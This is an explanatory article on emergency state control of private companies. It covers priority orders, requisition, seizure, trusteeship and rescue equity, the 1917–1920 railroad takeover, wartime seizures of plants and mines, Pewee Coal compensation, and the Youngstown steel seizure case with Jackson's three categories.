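# Emergency seizure, requisition and rescue of private companies, from the steel mills to AIG

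## What it means for a state to take control of a company

Governments sometimes take control of private companies in emergencies, such as when they need steel, ships and coal for a war, when a bank or insurer may be days from failure, or when hospitals run short of masks and machines in an epidemic. "Control" covers very different arrangements. A government may order a factory to fill its contract before anyone else's, leaving the owner in charge of almost everything, or it may buy all the shares and so buy out the owner completely. "Nationalization" properly means the transfer of a firm's ownership to the state, by statute or purchase, though people often use the word for both arrangements.

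A state can take five things from a company: its output, the use of its premises or goods, possession of the business, the owners' voting rights, and the shares. In practice, these differ in who runs the firm afterwards, who bears its losses, what the state owes the owners, and how the arrangement ends.

### Takings and just compensation

In the United States, the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". Such an appropriation is called a taking. Just compensation is normally the property's fair market value, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023) defines as what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Epstein and Peñalver agree in *The Fifth Amendment Takings Clause* that the rule rests on the principle that government should not single out isolated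 individuals.

A taking can be temporary, and a regulation that goes "too far" can be a taking even if the government does not physically occupy the property. Unless the regulation destroys all economic use of the property, courts weigh its economic impact, the owner's expectations when investing and the character of the government's action. Many restrictions are not takings under this test. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), Justice Burton held for the Supreme Court that a wartime order closing nonessential gold mines was not a taking, so the mine owners received no compensation. A government may therefore owe compensation for running a mine but not for closing it.

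Compensation generally covers the property taken but not the losses that follow from the taking. One exception came when the government occupied a laundry during the Second World War, and the Supreme Court made it pay for the customers the business lost. Owners who say that the government took their property without admitting it usually have to sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims, which, the Congressional Research Service notes, generally does not issue injunctions. The emergency may well be over by the time the parties argue about compensation.

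### The five objects of control

The state disturbs a firm least when it takes only the firm's output. A priority order, or rated order, is a government order that a firm must accept and fill before its other customers' orders. The best-known American authority for such orders is the Defense Production Act of 1950. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the act's first title allows the President to require businesses to accept and prioritize federal contracts for the national defense. The same title covers allocation, in which the government decides how to divide a scarce material, service or facility among users.

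Under the Department of Commerce's *Processing Defense Priorities and Allocation System (DPAS) Rated Orders* (2025), a firm in the United States must accept a valid rated order even if it has already made commitments to other customers. It must delay conflicting unrated work and place rated orders with the American suppliers it needs. It may refuse if, for instance, the buyer will not meet its regular terms of payment or the firm does not supply the item. The firm keeps its managers, its owners keep the profits and bear the losses, and its obligation ends when it delivers the order. The state pays for what it gets, and the rule reproduced in FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders* bars the firm from charging more than it would for a comparable unrated order.

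In a requisition, the state compels the transfer or use of particular goods, premises or services, and pays for them. A requisition can be quite narrow. The American statute *Procurement of ships and material during war* allows the government to take over only part of a factory. The owner's managers run the rest at the owner's risk. The state owes the value of any goods it keeps and the value of the use of any premises until it returns them.

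Seizure goes further, in that the state takes possession of a firm's plant or business, usually for a time, while the owners keep title. The state may remove the owners and use the property for something else, or it may keep the existing managers on as agents of the government. It usually pays the value of the property's use, in effect a rent. Possession ends when the state gives the business back, and the state may be able to choose the date. Under a provision on licensed power projects in the U.S. Code (2015), for example, the President keeps a project for as long as he thinks necessary and then restores it to whoever is entitled to it.

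The law on who bears the losses of a seized business is not fully settled. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), Justice Black reasoned that a government that takes possession of a business and operates it becomes its proprietor, entitled to the profits and liable for the losses unless the parties agree otherwise. Only three other justices joined him. Justice Reed, who supplied the fifth vote for the result, would have charged the government only with losses that its own acts had caused. The four dissenters would have awarded the owner nothing because it had not shown that the government had left it worse off.

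The remaining two objects involve equity, the owners' stake in a company, or what is left of its value after it has paid its debts. Companies divide equity into shares. An ordinary share usually carries both a claim on profits and a vote on who sits on the board, but a state can separate the claim from the vote.

A state can take control of a company through a trusteeship, in which a state-appointed person or agency exercises the owners' voting and management rights while the owners keep their shares. The company keeps its contracts and bank accounts. The trustee chooses the managers, but losses still reduce the value of the owners' shares. It is hard to say in general what the state owes the owners, because they still have their shares and there is no obvious sale price. A claim may become plausible only after the trustee's decisions have destroyed value. A trusteeship ends when the state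 returns the owners' rights or when the owners sell to someone the state finds acceptable.

Trusteeship resembles receivership, an older arrangement that often follows insolvency. A company is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, or when its debts exceed its assets. In a receivership, a court places property in the hands of a receiver. A treatise quoted in Snell & Wilmer's *Receivership Law Handbook* describes the receiver as an officer of the court who must care for the property and dispose of it under the court's orders. A government trustee answers to the government instead. The purposes can also differ. According to the reference entry *Receiver*, nobody may properly use receivership to gain control of a business from a person capable of managing it, which is what a state wants to do when it objects to a company's owner but not to its accounts.

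Taking shares is the most complete way to take over a company, because shares carry both the votes and the profits. The state may acquire existing shares, for which it owes the holders a price, or the company may issue new shares to the state in return for money. New shares are common in a rescue, in which the state gives public money to a failing firm on conditions. A state with a majority can choose the board and leave daily management to it. As a shareholder, the state bears losses in proportion to its stake, normally only up to the amount it has put in. It can exit by selling its shares, but nothing forces it to do so.

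### Command, agreement, and agreement under threat

A state can take control of any of these objects by command, by agreement, or by an agreement the firm signs because the alternative is worse.

A government that takes control by command needs legal authority but not the company's consent. The U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* provision sets out a process typical of American statutes. The President places an order for goods that the armed forces need. If the firm refuses to give the order precedence, or fails to deliver on time, he may take immediate possession of the plant and operate it, paying rent. Wilful refusal is also a felony, punishable by up to three years in prison. The President's power to take property without a statute is far more restricted than that of Congress, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Takings Clause*, which cites the 1952 decision in which the Supreme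 Court rejected President Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

Taking control by agreement raises few legal problems. The state buys the machines, leases the building or buys new shares, and the contract fixes the price. The parties can also settle in advance who bears the losses.

Agreement under threat is the hardest to classify because the board has approved a contract that looks like any other on paper. Whether the state took something depends on what would have happened if the board had refused, which no one can observe. If officials threaten to seize a firm unless it signs, the state itself would cause the harm, and the answer depends heavily on whether it had the power to do so. If they threaten to withhold a loan, the harm would come from the firm's creditors, and the state ordinarily has no duty to lend. In 2008 the insurer AIG was, in the words of Chief Judge Prost (2017), "on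 the brink of bankruptcy" when the government received a majority stake under an $85 billion loan. Some people have described that deal as a bargain, and others as a seizure to which the company formally agreed.

American courts have not produced a clear test. In *A & D Auto Sales, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Dyk (2014) considered claims by car dealers who had lost their franchises, allegedly because the government made the terminations a condition of rescuing General Motors and Chrysler. He found no fixed rule on whether the government is liable when it uses money to induce one party to destroy another's property. In *Colonial Chevrolet Co., Inc. et al v. USA* (2019), the Court of Federal Claims read his opinion to mean that a taking was possible if Chrysler's decision was not voluntary. After a full trial, that court found no coercion and no proof that the franchises would have had any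 value without the government's actions. The Federal Circuit (2020) affirmed the judgment. Because the claimants were dealers, the litigation did not settle what a rescued company's own shareholders could claim.

Permit law offers a partial analogy for conditions on emergency loans. A condition that a government attaches to a building permit must have an essential nexus with a legitimate public interest and be roughly proportional to the project's effects. The Supreme Court has called demands that would defeat the right to compensation "extortion". Applying the permit test to an emergency loan would be hard to justify, though, because a landowner already has land of some value, while an insolvent firm may have nothing left to protect.

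### One ventilator maker under each form

A hypothetical company in Ohio makes ventilators. It has one factory and 1,000 finished machines in stock. A foreign parent company owns all its shares, holds the designs and supplies a valve that every machine needs. When an epidemic begins, the price of a ventilator rises from $20,000 to $50,000. A foreign hospital has already contracted to buy 300 of the machines.

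Suppose the government first places a priority order for all 1,000. The hospital has to wait, and the maker is protected from the hospital's claim if it followed the rules. The government pays $20 million if the maker has kept its price at $20,000 for everyone, but if the maker charges all comparable customers $50,000, the rule against discrimination does not force the price down. The government can keep ordering from the factory, but it cannot order the parent company to keep shipping valves, because its orders have no authority outside the United States.

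Under a requisition, officials collect the 1,000 ventilators from the warehouse but gain no control over future production. The dispute is over price, because a willing buyer would pay $50,000 for each machine, but the government need not pay for value that it created itself. It would argue that its own emergency buying had caused much of the price increase. The foreign hospital probably gets nothing from the government. As Dyk recounts, when the government requisitioned a steel producer's entire output for a war effort, the Supreme Court refused compensation to a customer with a contract for some of that steel.

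Seizure also gives the government the factory and its future production, at least until the valves run out. Its legal basis would be shaky here. *Utilization of industry* concerns goods for the armed forces or the former Atomic Energy Commission, and the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* provision applies only in war or when war is imminent. Neither obviously covers ventilators for civilian hospitals. If Congress passed a new law and the factory lost $10 million in six months of government operation, $1 million of it from a pay rise that officials ordered, the government would owe the whole $10 million under Black's reasoning. Under Reed's, it would owe only the $1 million. Under the dissenters', it would owe nothing without proof that the owner would have done better on its own.

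A trustee would change less on the factory floor. The company would still own the machines and the factory, and the parent would still own the company, but the parent could no longer tell the managers to send the stock abroad. Profits and losses would still accrue to the parent's shares. The trustee could renegotiate the valve contract only on behalf of the Ohio side.

The state can also take control through shares. Suppose hospitals pay late and the maker runs out of cash. The parent holds all 100 shares. The government offers a loan in return for 400 new shares, which would give it 80 percent of the company, and the parent agrees because the company will otherwise be insolvent within a week. A year later the equity is worth $50 million, so the parent's fifth is worth $10 million. Compared with getting no loan, which would have left it with nothing, the parent is $10 million better off.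 But if the government had made the same loan at ordinary interest and taken no shares, the parent would have had perhaps $50 million, so by that comparison the government has cost it $40 million. Both calculations are correct. No-aid valuation, which prices the firm as if the state had given no support, uses the first comparison. Even if the government then bought all the parent's remaining shares, the designs and the valve plant would still be abroad.

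| What the state takes | Usual form | Who runs the firm | Who bears the losses | What the state owes | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Priority order or allocation | Owner's managers | Owners | Price of the goods, if it buys them | Delivery, or withdrawal of the order |
| Use of premises or goods | Requisition | Owner's managers, with what remains | Owners, on what remains | Value of the goods or of their use | Return of premises; goods may never come back |
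| Possession of the business | Seizure | The state, often through the same managers | Disputed: the state, wholly or in part | Value of the use, in effect rent | Return to the owners |
| Owners' votes | Trusteeship | Managers whom the trustee chooses | Owners | Unclear; depends on the statute | Return of the votes, or a sale |
| Shares | Nationalization or rescue | A board that the state chooses, if it has a majority | Shareholders, including the state, by stake | Price of existing shares, or money for new ones | Sale of the shares, if the state wishes |

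## Temporary possession of railroads, mines and factories in the world wars

A government that seizes a business, rather than buying it, eventually has to give it back. In the meantime, it can solve problems that a priority order can't. A priority order moves the government to the front of the queue, which does little good if workers are on strike or if many companies are coordinating badly. American railroads were coordinating badly by the end of 1917, and from 1941 labor disputes repeatedly stopped or threatened war production.

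### The railroads, 1917 to 1920

In 1916, Congress gave President Wilson two wartime powers over transportation. A naval appropriations law required railroads to give military traffic precedence in wartime if the President demanded it. An Army appropriations law allowed him to take possession of any transportation system in wartime, through the Secretary of War. The United States Railroad Administration's *Bulletin No. 4 (Revised)* (1919) reproduces both texts. The seizure clause is a single sentence that does not mention payment.

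By late 1917 the railroads had problems that giving military trains priority could not fix. *Transportation*, a chapter from the National Bureau of Economic Research, lists serious congestion, a shortage of workers, strike threats over pay, and doubts about whether the companies' voluntary cooperation broke the antitrust laws. Wilson gave another reason for taking over the railroads. A committee of railway executives had been trying to coordinate the lines, which cost some companies earnings, and the committee had no power to compensate them. Several had accepted the losses anyway, and Wilson thought it unfair to ask them to bear more.

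President Wilson issued his proclamation on December 26, 1917, and the government took possession of the railroads at noon two days later. William McAdoo, the Secretary of the Treasury, also became Director General of Railroads. The companies' boards, officers and employees continued to work in the companies' names until he ordered otherwise, and the companies could keep paying their regular dividends. According to the magazine Financial History (2024), the director general filled the supervisory posts with experienced railroad managers but told them to put aside their loyalty to their own companies.

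Three months later, the Federal Control Act (U.S. Congress, 1918) let the President guarantee each company an annual sum of up to its average operating income over the three years to June 30, 1917. A railroad that had earned $8 million, $10 million and $12 million in those years could be guaranteed $10 million a year. The company would receive that amount whatever the railroad earned under government operation, so the Treasury would make up the missing $3 million in a year when it earned $7 million and keep the extra $3 million in a year when it earned $13 million.

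The act also let the President agree on a different sum with a company whose base years were plainly unrepresentative, for instance because it had been in receivership. If they could not agree, he could pay the company up to 90 percent of the estimated amount while a board of three referees considered its claim, and the company could then go to the Court of Claims. The government had to return each line in substantially as good repair as it had found it. It could order a company to build extensions or terminals at the company's expense, though the company could claim for any resulting loss. Federal control had to end within 21 months of the proclamation that ratifications of the peace treaty had been exchanged.

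The government gave the railroads back on March 1, 1920. Time magazine later reported an estimate by James C. Davis, then the Director General, that expenses had exceeded receipts by $1,123.5 million over 26 months and that a further guarantee of the companies' earnings for six months after the return had cost $536 million, for a total of about $1.66 billion. The companies were also claiming $768 million for poor maintenance.

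These losses are weak evidence that officials ran the lines badly. The guarantee fixed what the owners received regardless of costs and traffic, and private managers had trouble too. The *Memorandum on the Railroad Situation* (1921) put the large railroads' net earnings at $516 million in 1919 and only $62 million in 1920, even though the owners were back in charge for ten months of 1920. In *Financial History*, Martorelli (2024) considers the experiment reasonably successful but controversial.

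### Seizure in labor disputes, 1941 to 1945

In the Second World War the government mostly seized individual businesses, usually because of a labor dispute. Under section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act of 1940, it could seize firms that refused compulsory orders. Roosevelt's *Letter on Taking Over Plants Refusing Government Orders for Defense Materials* described the procedure to his Secretary of War. The Secretary could place an order if he and a defense commission agreed it was necessary. If the firm refused, the Secretary was to send the case to the President with recommendations.

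This procedure was better suited to an uncooperative manufacturer than to a strike, when the company may be eager to deliver. In June 1943 Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act (the Smith-Connally Act), which extended the seizure power to plants and mines where a labor dispute threatened war production. The act lapsed after the war, so Truman could not rely on it when he ordered the steel mills seized in 1952.

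When the United States entered the war, labor and management leaders promised not to use economic force in their disputes and agreed to accept the decisions of a new body, the National War Labor Board. Those decisions were not legally binding. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (Fairchild and Grossman, 1959), an official Army history, describes how seizure gradually became the way to enforce them.

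In 1941 the War Department took over North American Aviation, an aircraft maker whose workers were on strike, only to restore production, and the workers returned to work. Later that year it seized Air Associates, an aircraft parts maker whose managers had repeatedly defied federal labor boards, this time also to enforce the boards' decisions. In August 1942 it seized S. A. Woods, a Boston maker of shells and woodworking machinery, even though the shell plant was in full production. The union had not gone on strike because the labor board had assured it that the government would enforce the board's order.

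By November 1943 the Army was in charge of tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts, whose leather went into pocketbooks and other civilian goods. John Ohly, an official in the War Department's labor branch, admitted in a memo that "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such"; it wanted to make sure that nobody got away with a wartime strike.

The government seized businesses dozens of times during the war, though the number depends on what one counts. A single order in May 1943 led to the seizure of most of the country's coal mines, while at Salem the Army took over only the 13 tanneries on strike, out of about 30. The government acted against strikers at North American and Salem, and against managers at Air Associates and Woods.

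### How the Army took over a plant

A seizure usually began when a company or union rejected a labor board's decision and the board referred the dispute to the President. He then issued an executive order directing the Secretary of War to take possession. In one such order, Roosevelt told the Secretary to let the managers keep their functions "to the maximum degree possible" and authorized him to protect the plant and its workers.

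A seizure could happen quickly. Fairchild and Grossman recount that on October 30, 1941, the War Department recommended seizing Air Associates. The executive order followed within a few hours, and Colonel Roy Jones, an Air Forces procurement officer, took possession the next morning.

According to Black, the government required every coal mine it took over to fly the American flag and post placards reading "United States Property". It also required mine officials to agree to act as its agents.

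The Army then had to find out the existing pay and working conditions, because the Smith-Connally Act required it to maintain them unless they were illegal or seriously limited production. It also had to apply any changes the labor board had ordered, which was often difficult. The board wrote its orders in broad terms, assuming that the company and union would work out the details, so the Army sometimes had to ask the board for further instructions.

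Most companies cooperated, and the Army used them as its agents. Managers kept running the plants with somewhat less freedom than before. In the first few days, the Army sometimes insisted on approving any serious punishment of workers, because supervisors could be eager to get even with strikers. It left ordinary grievances to the company, but if the existing grievance procedure did not provide for arbitration, the Army took part in the final stage and normally followed the advice of an impartial outsider.

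A seized plant might run on government money or on the company's own, which caused some odd problems. At Woods, the Army wasn't sure it could legally use federal funds to pay a retroactive wage increase the company had already agreed to. Air Associates was so short of money that it might not have been able to afford the union's wage demands, so it received advance payments on its Army and Navy contracts. War Department guidance suggested that the Army withdraw at the end of a shift if government funds were paying for operations, and during a shift if company funds were.

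Before withdrawing, the Army tried to settle pending grievances, hand over any union dues it held and get the company and the union to sign a contract. A labor officer was supposed to meet the local union leaders, explain why the Army was leaving and urge them to keep the peace, but withdrawals did not always go as planned.

The Army held Air Associates for only two months, but it stayed at Woods for three years. The Woods managers refused to cooperate, and they owned a controlling interest, so no board of directors could replace them. The Army hired the Murray Company of Texas, which made cotton-processing machinery, to run the plants. The Army eventually had cheaper sources of shells, but by then woodworking machinery was scarce, and Murray was reluctant to keep making it without the more profitable shell contracts. The War Department therefore kept ordering shells it did not need.

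Fairchild and Grossman judge seizure an unqualified success at maintaining production, but effective at enforcing labor policy only while it lasted. Even their verdict on production seems generous, given what happened at Air Associates after the Army returned the company. At the Army's urging, the board had replaced the managers who would not negotiate. Within three months of the Army's departure, the company was behind on production again, and it improved only when the old managers regained control.

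### Montgomery Ward

Montgomery Ward sold goods through stores and by mail order, and manufactured almost nothing. Early in 1944 the company refused to deal with a union in Chicago, saying the union no longer represented a majority of the workers. The labor board ordered the company to extend the union's contract until an election. The company refused, and the workers went on strike. The Department of Commerce then took over the properties for two weeks, during which the union won a new election. As soon as the government left, the company refused to renew the contract, objecting, among other things, to a clause that would have required union members to stay in the union while the contract lasted.

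The board referred the dispute to the President on December 20, 1944. The War Department did not want to run a mail-order business. It argued that a seizure would be an improper military intrusion into civilian life and would divert troops from combat at a bad time. But the Commerce Department's attempt had gone badly, and no one else seemed able to do the job.

The Army began taking over on December 28. Management, under chairman Sewell Avery, refused to cooperate at all, so officers had to impound the company's records and dismiss store managers and senior supervisors. They also had to seize several establishments outside the dispute because the others could not operate without them.

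The seizure was also legally doubtful, because the 1943 act covered manufacture, production and mining, and it was not obvious that a shop did any of these. A federal district court held the seizure illegal but left the Army in place while the government appealed. The Army was afraid of prejudicing its case, so it did very little about the union's main demands for nearly six months, until a court of appeals reversed the decision in June 1945. Disputes over the company's revenues then slowed it down further. It left in October, after the war had ended, having held the stores for about ten months and put most of the demands into effect.

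### Whether possession was real

Ward was unusual because most seizures left the same people running the business, so the government's control may seem to have been only nominal. When the government seized Pewee Coal's mine in 1943, it appointed the company's president as operating manager and told him to go on mining and selling coal, according to the U.S. Court of Claims' *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States* (1950).

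The miners' union made this objection in *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), which concerned a later seizure of the mines, in 1946. It argued that the government's role was mostly "fictional" and otherwise "nominal". This mattered because federal law restricted the power of courts to forbid strikes against private employers. The government had obtained a court order against a strike, and the union and its president, John L. Lewis, had disobeyed it. The Supreme Court held that the restriction did not protect them, because the government was now the miners' employer, and it upheld their convictions for contempt. Black later quoted the decision's description of the mines as government facilities "in as complete a sense as if the Government held full title and ownership".

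When Pewee sued for compensation over the 1943 seizure, however, the government denied that it was a taking. Black replied that the taking followed almost as a matter of course from the decision against the miners. He refused to treat the seizure as a sham after the government had gone to great lengths to present it as genuine.

The objection is mostly right about the daily work but mostly wrong about the disputed decisions. Montgomery Ward, for example, had refused to give its unions information about individual wage rates, and the Army gave it to them. McAdoo left the railroads' boards in place, but his orders overrode theirs. The government usually wanted to change only a few decisions, so it had no reason to replace people who knew how to dig coal or run trains. It did depend on their cooperation, though, and had a harder time at Woods and Ward, where it didn't get it.

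### What the government owed

The usual measure of compensation is the value of the property's use, which is fairly easy to estimate for an ordinary building. When the government took over space from General Motors in 1942, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounts, a real estate expert could testify about its fair rental value. But nobody rents out a working coal mine or railroad for an uncertain number of months, so there is no market price for its use.

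Pewee avoided this problem by asking for its losses instead of rent. It had lost $36,128.96 in the five and a half months of government control. The Court of Claims awarded it $2,241.26, the part of the loss that the court attributed to government operation. This was mainly the cost of following a War Labor Board decision that gave the miners a larger vacation allowance and refunded charges such as lamp rental. Pewee did not appeal for the rest. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), a divided Supreme Court upheld the award.

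Black thought that a government operating a business must normally bear all of the business's losses, so he considered it irrelevant that Pewee might have lost even more without the seizure. Justice Reed, who would have charged the government only for losses that it had caused, warned that Black's rule would be disastrous if the government had to take over railroads or mines with a long record of losses. The dissenters pointed out that the Court of Claims had not found that the mine could have operated without the concessions to the miners, and had not determined what Pewee would have lost if the strike had continued. They relied on a case in which a railroad's owner recovered nothing because federal control during the First World War had not cost it anything.

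Reed's rule seems fairer on these facts. Under Black's, unless Pewee had agreed to bear some of the losses, the government would have owed it a further $33,887.70 that the Court of Claims had not traced to anything the government did. A company that was losing money anyway would therefore gain from being seized. But Black's rule is much easier to apply, because it requires only the accounts, while Reed's requires a court to work out what would have happened without the seizure. Most railroads avoided this dispute in 1918 because Congress offered them a compensation formula within three months of the takeover. The coal companies had no such formula, and Pewee waited until 1951 for a final judgment on five months of government control in 1943.

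## Seizure without a statute and Jackson's three categories

By Justice Felix Frankfurter's count, Roosevelt carried out twelve seizures before Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act in June 1943, and existing statutes supported only three of them. The Supreme Court did not settle during the war whether a President needs a statute to take over a business. The question reached the justices in 1952, after President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills. American judges still turn first to the resulting decision, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, when a President claims emergency powers.

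### The steel dispute

Late in 1951, while American troops were fighting in Korea, the steel companies and the United Steelworkers of America failed to agree on a new contract. The union announced a strike for the end of December. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, which ran wartime wage controls, and the union postponed the strike while the board considered it. In March 1952 the board recommended terms that the union accepted and the companies rejected. The companies wanted permission for a large increase in steel prices, which Truman thought would wreck his program to control inflation.

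The union then called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. A few hours before the deadline, Truman issued Executive Order 10340, which directed his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to serve as operating managers for the United States. As in the wartime seizures, the managers kept their jobs and the companies could keep paying dividends. But the order also let Sawyer set the terms of employment, so he could have given the workers the raise the companies had refused.

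Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again on April 21, saying that Congress could reject his action, but it did nothing. The companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer. On April 30 a federal district court forbade him to continue the seizure, but a court of appeals suspended that order the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, heard argument on May 12 and 13, and ruled six to three for the companies on June 2.

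The steelworkers went on strike at once. Truman asked Congress for a law allowing him to seize the mills, but Congress did not pass one. The strike lasted 53 days and ended with a settlement on July 24. The workers got a raise, and the government let the companies raise their prices, though by less than they had wanted.

### The statutes Truman passed over

Truman could have used the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which Congress had passed over his veto. It lets a President who believes that a strike will imperil national health or safety appoint a board of inquiry and then ask a court to forbid the strike for up to 80 days. If the dispute continues after that, the President must report to Congress with recommendations. Truman objected that the steelworkers had already worked without a contract for about 100 days, and that an injunction would force them to do so for another long period. The act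 also could only have delayed the strike.

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 allowed seizure. It is still in force as the *Utilization of industry* provision on compulsory military orders. The 1940 version had covered only producers who "refused" an order, but the 1948 act also covered those who failed to fill one, so a company whose workers were on strike might well have been open to seizure. Justice Tom Clark thought Truman could have ordered the steel needed for defense and had the mills ship it directly to the makers of planes, tanks and munitions. The orders would not have had to cover a mill's whole capacity.

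Using section 18 would not have been slow, either. Clark found that in September 1918 the War Department had served a compulsory order on a Pennsylvania enameling company and seized its plant the same day. He noted that the government never explained, in its briefs or oral argument, why it had not used section 18.

The government said it had not used Title II of the Defense Production Act because the procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Title II at that time allowed the President to requisition equipment and to acquire real property by condemnation, the ordinary court procedure for compulsory purchase. The government may have been right about condemning dozens of steel mills in a few days, but the dispute had been going on since December.

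Congress had also considered giving the President a general power to seize strikebound plants but decided against it. During the Taft-Hartley debate in 1947, a member of the House proposed letting the President seize any industry where a threatened stoppage endangered public health or security. The House rejected the amendment by more than three to one. Senator Robert Taft, one of the act's sponsors, said he might support such a power for a particular emergency but would not enact it in advance. Unions and companies both disliked seizure. Taft also feared that whichever side expected better treatment from the government would stop bargaining seriously.

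### The case for the seizure

The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized the seizure. They argued that a strike would soon leave troops in Korea short of arms and ammunition, because nearly all weapons contained steel. The President had to be able to prevent this, they said, because the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in him, makes him commander in chief, and requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Those laws included price controls and the defense programs for which Congress had appropriated $130 billion since the Korean War began. A strike would have defeated the defense programs, but the price increase that might have prevented it would have defeated the controls.

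The lawyers then cited earlier seizures by presidents. Lincoln had seized railroad and telegraph lines around Washington without a statute, and Congress had later approved. In June 1941, before the United States entered the Second World War, Roosevelt had seized the North American Aviation plant in California on his own authority. The lawyers also argued that the companies did not need an injunction, because they could sue for compensation later if the seizure turned out to be illegal.

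The dissenters quoted earlier defenses of presidential power by two opponents of the steel seizure. Robert Jackson, now one of the nine justices, had defended the North American seizure when he was Roosevelt's Attorney General, and the dissenters quoted him at length. John W. Davis, who argued the case for the steel companies, had written a government brief in 1914 claiming broad powers for the President to act where Congress had not.

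### The opinions

Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court reasoned that the President's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized the order, and Congress had refused to pass one in 1947. The President's military power did not extend to taking private property to stop labor disputes at home, which Black called "a job for the Nation's lawmakers". The duty to execute the laws did not authorize the order either, because the order set out Truman's own policy, much as a statute would. Even if earlier Presidents had seized businesses without Congress's permission, Congress had not lost its authority.

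Black was also unconvinced that the companies could simply sue for money afterwards. Earlier decisions had cast doubt on whether the government must pay for property that its officials took unlawfully, and the damage to a working steel business would be hard to measure. An owner could therefore be worse off after an illegal seizure than after a legal one. Justice William Douglas argued that the government must pay for what it seizes and only Congress can raise the money, so only Congress can authorize a seizure or make one lawful afterwards.

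Frankfurter joined Black's opinion but thought the issue more complicated. He accepted that a long, unbroken practice, which Congress knew about and never questioned, could show what the Constitution means by executive power. The Court had relied on such a practice in *United States v. Midwest Oil* (1915), after President Taft tried to save oil by withdrawing from sale some public lands that Congress had opened to buyers. Presidents had made 252 such withdrawals over 80 years, so the Court accepted what otherwise looked like plain disobedience. Frankfurter found only three seizures comparable to Truman's, all between June and December 1941. He also counted at least 16 occasions since 1916 on which Congress had allowed seizures, always with limits on when, how or for how long.

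Chief Justice Fred Vinson, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, thought the majority had reduced the President to a messenger boy who could report a disaster to Congress but do nothing to prevent it. He argued that no statute prohibited the seizure and that Truman had kept the mills open only until Congress could decide, much as a judge preserves the status quo until trial. Truman had also tried a procedure based on the Defense Production Act, which had delayed the strike for 99 days, longer than Taft-Hartley could have done.

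Vinson's claim that Congress could still end the seizure is weaker than it looks, because Congress might have needed two-thirds of both houses to override Truman's veto. If the President must ask Congress first, he needs only a majority in each house, but the mills may close while he waits. The disagreement was about who should have to get a law passed, and whether the mills would keep running in the meantime.

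The six justices in the 6–3 majority also disagreed about how far a President could act without Congress. Clark, who concurred only in the judgment, believed that the President has extensive authority in a grave emergency but must follow any procedure Congress has laid down for it. Justice Harold Burton left open what a President could do about an imminent invasion. Frankfurter declined to say what he would have thought of a brief seizure that ended automatically unless Congress approved it. Only Black and Douglas wrote as though a President could never seize a business without Congress, and Douglas made an exception for military operations.

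### Whether steel was about to run out

The government supported its claim of an emergency with sworn statements from senior officials. Defense Secretary Robert Lovett said that a stoppage would immediately cut the production of weapons and munitions. Military goods took 84 percent of the country's output of certain alloy steels. Ammunition took 35 percent of another form of steel, and 80 percent of that ammunition was going to Korea, so roughly 28 percent of that steel went there. Other officials said there were no appreciable stocks of steel.

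The companies offered no evidence against any of this, and Vinson emphasized that. But the officials made their statements before any hearing of evidence, so no one had cross-examined them, and the companies did not need to win this point to win the case. The figures also concern how steel was divided among its users, and nothing in Vinson's account of the statements gives the number of weeks the army could fight with the shells it already had. It is quite plausible that steel stocks were low, because military demand had grown faster than capacity since 1950, but that does not show that ammunition stocks were low.

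The government had told the district court that even a brief stoppage would endanger the nation. The strike then closed the mills for more than seven weeks, and American forces fought on in Korea until the armistice a year later. This counts against the claim that disaster was imminent, though a stoppage that long must have reduced the output of weapons. Clark's suggestion seems right for the danger that Lovett described. If the problem was alloy steel and shell steel, the government needed specific products from specific mills, and it had a statute for ordering them.

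Black thought Truman would have lacked the power to seize the mills even if every figure had been correct and the shells had been about to run out. Clark and Vinson thought the gravity of an emergency could matter, so under their approach a court might eventually have to examine claims like Lovett's.

### Jackson's three categories

Jackson also joined Black's opinion, but lawyers now cite his own concurrence more often. He thought presidential powers "are not fixed but fluctuate" depending on whether Congress agrees with the President. He sorted the situations that could arise into groups, though he called the grouping somewhat over-simplified.

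1. **Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication.** The President's authority is at its maximum. He has all his own powers plus all those that Congress can delegate. If a court still finds the action unconstitutional, this usually means that the federal government as a whole lacks the power. Wilson's seizure of the railroads under the 1916 act belongs here.
2. **Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority.** The President has only his own powers. But there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may both have authority, or in which nobody is sure who has it. If Congress is passive, this may in practice allow or even invite him to act. Jackson's example was Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the right of prisoners to have a court review their detention. The Constitution does not say who may suspend it, and Congress eventually ratified what Lincoln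 had done.
3. **The action is incompatible with the expressed or implied will of Congress.** The President's power is "at its lowest ebb". He has his own powers minus any that Congress has over the matter, and a court can uphold him only by finding that Congress may not act on the subject at all. Jackson's example was Roosevelt's attempt to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which the Court rejected in 1935.

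The government had admitted that Congress had not authorized the steel seizure, but Jackson thought Congress had already legislated on the subject. It had provided for seizing plants that failed to fill compulsory orders, for condemning property the government needed, and for dealing with strikes that threatened the wider economy. Truman had used none of these procedures, so he could win only if Congress had no power to control the seizure of strikebound industries. Jackson thought Congress plainly had that power, because the Constitution authorizes it to raise and support armies, which includes deciding how to supply them.

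Jackson rejected the argument that sending troops to Korea gave Truman the power to seize steel for them. Under that argument, a President could enlarge his power at home by starting a military venture abroad. Jackson also distinguished the 1941 seizure of North American, which he had defended for the government. He said that the company's owners had all but consented to it, and that the strikers had broken their union's agreement and were keeping people away from government property. He added that his earlier advocacy for a client should not bind him as a judge.

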